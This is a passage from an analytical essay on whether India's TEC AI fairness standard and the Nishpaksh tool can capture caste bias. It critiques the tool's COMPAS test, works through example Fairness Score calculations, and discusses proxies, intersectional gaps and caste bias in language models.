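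Caste is a traditional Indian system of ranked hereditary groups. Dalits, whom other castes once treated as "untouchable", were ranked at the bottom and still face discrimination. The law lists many Dalit communities as Scheduled Castes and many indigenous communities as Scheduled Tribes. The two categories together made up about a quarter of the population in the 2011 census.

Officials had connected caste with AI before TEC began its work. NITI Aayog's *Working Document* (2020), a discussion draft for an expert consultation, named religion, race, caste and gender as grounds on which AI could be unfair. TEC's draft started from NITI Aayog's principles, so TEC presumably knew of the issue. Industry did not publicly press TEC on it. BSA objected to prescriptive scoring without mentioning caste, and NASSCOM's published summary of its comments does not mention caste either, though it warns that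 fairness differs between sectors.

### The COMPAS test

Prakash and colleagues pay more attention to Indian categories in their paper on Nishpaksh. They warn that caste, region and economic background can act as "proxies for bias", and claim that the tool includes "India-specific demographic attributes" and a way to detect proxies. But they do not specify the attributes or explain how the detection works, and they report no results for either from their one experiment.

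The experiment uses COMPAS, a set of American criminal-justice records that researchers often use to test fairness tools. The records include whether each defendant reoffended within two years. Prakash and colleagues compared white defendants with everyone else, and men with women. They trained a "fair" baseline model, with constraints meant to equalise the groups' rates of favourable predictions, and two models without constraints, one using racial features and the other gender features. In the results below, 0 means parity on every metric.

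| Metric | "Fair" baseline | Racial bias model | Gender bias model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | 0.187 | 0.106 | −0.287 |
| Normalised disparate impact | 0.753 | 0.368 | −0.699 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.226 | 0.094 | −0.368 |
| Average odds difference | 0.176 | 0.074 | −0.273 |
| Equalized odds | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.273 |

In Prakash and colleagues' table, the racial bias model is closer to parity than the baseline on all five metrics, although they conclude that the baseline is closest. The baseline's normalised disparate impact (the ratio of the two groups' rates, minus 1) means that one group received the outcome 75 per cent more often than the other.

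The paper does not say which attribute the baseline column covers. If the baseline figures compare men with women and the racial bias figures compare white defendants with others, the two columns cannot show which model is fairer. Either way, a statistical parity difference of 0.187 is well outside the 2022 paper's tolerance of 0.1 and is a strange result for a model trained to equalise that quantity.

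The equalized-odds figures also conflict with the paper's formula. If a is the gap between the groups' false positive rates and b is the gap between their true positive rates, the average odds difference is (a + b)/2 and equalized odds is |a| + |b|. Since |a| + |b| is never less than |a + b|, equalized odds must be at least twice the size of the average odds difference, but in the table the two are the same size for every model. If the other figures are right, the equalized-odds row should read 0.352, 0.148 and 0.546.

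It is also unclear what the predictions mean. In the paper's data, 1 means reoffending, but its formulas treat 1 as the favourable outcome. If the gender bias model's first two figures compare men with women as the paper defines them, they imply that the model predicted a 1 for about 12 per cent of men and 41 per cent of women. If 1 means reoffending, the model predicted that women would reoffend more than three times as often as men. If 1 means not reoffending, it predicted that about 88 per cent of men would reoffend, in a dataset where fewer than half of defendants did. Neither result is plausible, so the authors may have mislabelled the groups.

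Prakash and colleagues give no Bias Index or Fairness Score for any of the models, although they present the experiment as evidence that Nishpaksh produces standardised scores. Calculating the index from the figures they do report shows how much the result depends on Nishpaksh measuring gaps from the baseline rather than from the ideal values.

| Bias Index measured from | "Fair" baseline | Racial bias model | Gender bias model |
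|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal values | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| The baseline | 0 | 0.20 | 0.76 |

Measuring bias from the baseline makes the baseline look perfect, even though it has about twice the bias of the racial bias model when both are measured from the ideal. If the columns do concern different attributes, subtracting one from another makes no sense.

These faults are in the tool's published test, not in the standard's formula. But the test is no evidence that Nishpaksh works well on Indian data. A better test was possible, because India's National Family Health Survey records respondents' caste or tribe and their religion. Researchers could train a simple model on the survey data and check whether the tool detects a known caste gap.

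### Adding caste to the loan model

An assessor can apply the 2022 formula to caste, religion, mother tongue or home state in the same way as to race or gender, provided the data exist. This flexibility is the best argument for the standard in India, and an advantage over a fixed list of attributes from another country.

The bank in the earlier example had a Fairness Score of about 0.88, from a Bias Index of about 0.13 for gender and 0.10 for residence. Suppose it also compares Dalit applicants with others and finds gaps of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 on the same three metrics. The Bias Index for caste is

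BI = √[(0.30² + 0.25² + 0.20²) / 3] ≈ 0.25

and the Fairness Score becomes

FS = 1 − √[(0.0175 + 0.0100 + 0.0642) / 3] ≈ 0.83

The numbers in the second formula are the squared indexes for gender, residence and caste. The caste index is two and a half times the 2022 paper's limit of 0.1, but the overall score falls by only 0.05 because the formula averages caste with gender and residence, on which the bank does better.

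If the bank has never recorded caste, its score stays at 0.88. A lender that doesn't ask about caste therefore gets a better rating than one that asks and reports what it finds. This seems a more serious weakness than the averaging, because an untested attribute has no Bias Index to reveal the problem.

Agarwal and colleagues raised part of this problem in 2022 when they asked who decides which attributes count as protected, a question they left to further research. As a partial remedy, TEC could extend their rule on disclosing a skipped training-data check so that it also covers caste. A bank's report would then have to state that it had no caste data and that its score of 0.88 covers only gender and residence.

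### Missing data and proxies

Some organisations already hold caste data. Public universities and government employers reserve places for Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes (another official category of disadvantaged communities), so they have to record who belongs to each group. The standard would suit a model that ranks applicants for a government scholarship. A private lender may not record caste, and many applicants would understandably distrust a bank that started asking about it.

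Caste can affect a model's decisions even when the records omit it, because a surname, postcode or parent's occupation can reveal it. A model can use these details to learn caste patterns in past lending decisions. NASSCOM asked TEC to include a step in bias testing that obscures personal identifiers when developers build a model. Hiding surnames would remove one proxy for caste but leave the postcode. If assessors also lost access to the names, they would lose one of the few ways to estimate who is Dalit.

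Estimates of this kind tend to understate the bias. Suppose an assessor guesses caste from surnames, the two groups are the same size, and a fifth of the guesses in each group are wrong. The group labelled Dalit is then 80 per cent Dalit and 20 per cent other applicants, and the comparison group has the reverse mix. If the mistakes are unrelated to the bank's decisions, a true gap of 0.30 in approval rates shrinks to (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.30, or 0.18. The assessor would still notice a gap of that size, but a true gap of 0.15 would shrink to 0.09 and pass.

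NASSCOM also wanted the standard to detect bias using explainability methods, which identify the inputs that drive a model's decisions. This might help when caste data are missing. If the loan model relied heavily on postcode, the assessor could check whether postcode helps predict repayment beyond what income and credit history already predict. Heavy reliance on postcode would be a reason to investigate, but would not measure caste bias.

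### Choosing the groups

The metrics require one privileged and one unprivileged group, but caste does not divide neatly into two, and neither does race. In their 2022 experiments, Agarwal and colleagues compared white people with everyone "other than White", and Prakash and colleagues did much the same with COMPAS. But when discussing image labels in 2025, Agarwal and colleagues warned that a label such as "non-white" can hide the diversity within a group.

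In India, a broad caste category could hide unfairness to the people most at risk. For example, a lender might approve 60 per cent of applicants from dominant castes, 58 per cent of 400 applicants from Other Backward Classes, and 35 per cent of 100 Dalit applicants. If the assessor puts everyone outside the dominant castes in one group, that group's approval rate is 53.4 per cent. The gap between this group and the dominant castes is 0.066, which is within the usual tolerance, although the gap for Dalits alone is 0.25.

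The 1950 order that defines the Scheduled Castes excludes Christian and Muslim Dalits, so a fairness test that used only Scheduled Caste status would count them in the comparison group.

The 2022 paper acknowledges that an organisation could get a favourable result by manipulating which groups it treats as privileged and unprivileged. It also says that the same person might be privileged in one use of a system and unprivileged in another, which makes strict rules difficult. A caste may own most of the land in one district and have little influence in the next. If organisations published the groups they chose and their reasons, outsiders could at least object.

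Finer groups are also smaller, so their approval rates are less certain. If a bank approved half of 20 applicants from a Scheduled Tribe, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 22 percentage points either way. Nishpaksh calculates confidence intervals, so an assessor who found a wide one could collect more cases before deciding whether the bank had a problem.

### People disadvantaged on two attributes

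A system can pass separate fairness tests for caste and gender while treating Dalit women badly. Suppose the bank has 100 applicants in each of four groups: Dalit women, Dalit men, other women and other men.

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant castes | 60 approved | 60 approved | 60% |
| Dalits | 60 approved | 40 approved | 50% |
| Both | 60% | 50% | |

The gaps between men and women and between the castes are both 0.10. If the other metrics gave the same gaps, both Bias Indexes would be 0.10 and the Fairness Score would be 0.90, so the model would count as fair even though Dalit women are 20 percentage points behind everyone else.

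In 2022 Agarwal and colleagues chose to test attributes one at a time because they considered testing them all together too difficult. That is a reasonable argument against testing every combination, since five attributes with two groups each already produce 32, but a weaker one against testing one or two combinations that are likely to matter. "Dalit women compared with everyone else" could be entered in the formula as a single attribute, and on these figures its Bias Index would be 0.20. To calculate this, the bank would need to know each applicant's caste and gender.

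### Research on fairness in India

*Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, by Sambasivan and colleagues (2021), is the best-known study of how well fairness methods capture unfairness in India. It came out two years before the TEC standard, so it criticises fairness methods in general. It draws on interviews with 36 people and an examination of how organisations were using algorithms in India. It concludes that the usual methods rest on Western assumptions about which groups matter, how reliable data are and what people can do about a bad decision.

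One of these assumptions is that each record corresponds to one person. Women in India often share or borrow phones, so a lender that judges applicants by their phone use might score a woman on her husband's habits. Her gender would be recorded correctly but the phone data would describe someone else, and adding caste to the formula would not fix this.

People can also be missing from the data. Agarwal and Agarwal recognise that historical discrimination and restricted access to services leave some communities under-represented, and that their records may be less complete or accurate. The loan example has this weakness because it tests the model only on past borrowers, the only people with repayment records. It cannot show how the model would treat people whom the bank has always turned away. The standard's questionnaire can cover this issue, and Nishpaksh's version includes questions about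 historical bias and representation, but the Fairness Score does not include the answers.

Sambasivan and colleagues also warned that adapting a model's fairness to local conditions could be "window dressing" if the communities it affects have no power over the model. This is a good argument against treating a high Fairness Score as sufficient, but a weaker one against measuring fairness, because a Dalit applicants' group challenging the bank would be in a stronger position with a published caste gap of 0.30 than without one.

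Officials at TEC hold some similar views. Agarwal and Agarwal wrote in 2022 that fairness depends on region and culture, and that a face recognition model trained on European faces is more likely to be unbiased in France than in India. They also thought tolerance for bias varies by region. This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 paper on the Fairness Score, which says that an excellent metric should be universally accepted so that people everywhere receive uniform justice. A common formula could still work with local attributes and limits, but a score of 0.9 would then mean different things in different places.

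### Images, text and language models

Much of the recent research on caste and AI concerns language models, but the standard's methods are for tabular data and do not fit them. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth et al., 2025) compared census figures with the religions and castes of characters in more than 7,200 stories that GPT-4 Turbo wrote about events such as Indian weddings. Dominant groups appeared far more often than their share of the population, and asking for diversity had limited and inconsistent effects. *DECASTE* (Vijayaraghavan et al., 2025) tested several language models on social, economic, educational and political themes and found that they treated oppressed and dominant castes differently. Neither study evaluates the TEC standard, and newer models may behave differently.

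In 2025, Agarwal and colleagues proposed extensions that would cover such models, but their list of biases in language models includes religion, nationality and occupation and leaves out caste.

For images, their simplest proposal is to convert visible characteristics into a table, so that an assessor can check whether a dataset has enough people of each age and gender. This would not work directly for caste, which nobody can reliably read from a face. They also suggest testing a model on images from a different dataset, and using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. A saliency map might reveal, for example, that a video-based hiring tool was focusing on an applicant's turban or headscarf.

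Most of their proposals for text use embeddings, the lists of numbers with which language software represents words. The Word Embedding Association Test checks whether a word w, such as "engineer", is closer to a set of male words A than to a set of female words B:

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

Here a and b stand for the words in each set, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is higher when two words have similar embeddings. A score of zero means that "engineer" is equally close to both sets. A related test does the same for whole sentences. Another method measures how far a word lies along the line from "she" to "he". A fourth swaps the genders in a text to see whether the model performs equally well.

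All four would need some adapting before they could detect caste bias. Caste has no equivalent of "he" and "she", so an assessor would probably use surnames. But an Indian surname can also suggest a religion, a region and a language, so if a model wrote a warmer job reference when the surname in the prompt changed, caste might not be the reason. Using several surnames for each caste within one region and religion would make the result easier to interpret.

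For language models, Agarwal and colleagues also propose comparing the probabilities a model gives to two sentences that differ only in the group they mention. A company that sells a chatbot might not disclose these probabilities. Tests of the text a model produces, like the one by Seth and colleagues, need only ordinary access to the model.

TEC would then have to decide how to turn such results into a Bias Index. Unlike a loan decision, a wedding story has no favourable outcome to count. TEC could use census shares as the ideal values, though it is debatable whether every set of stories should match the census.

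It is unclear whether TEC has adopted any of the proposed extensions. Prakash and colleagues plan to add support for text and images to Nishpaksh. Until they do, a bank can use the tool to test its loan approval model, but not a chatbot that tells applicants why they were refused.
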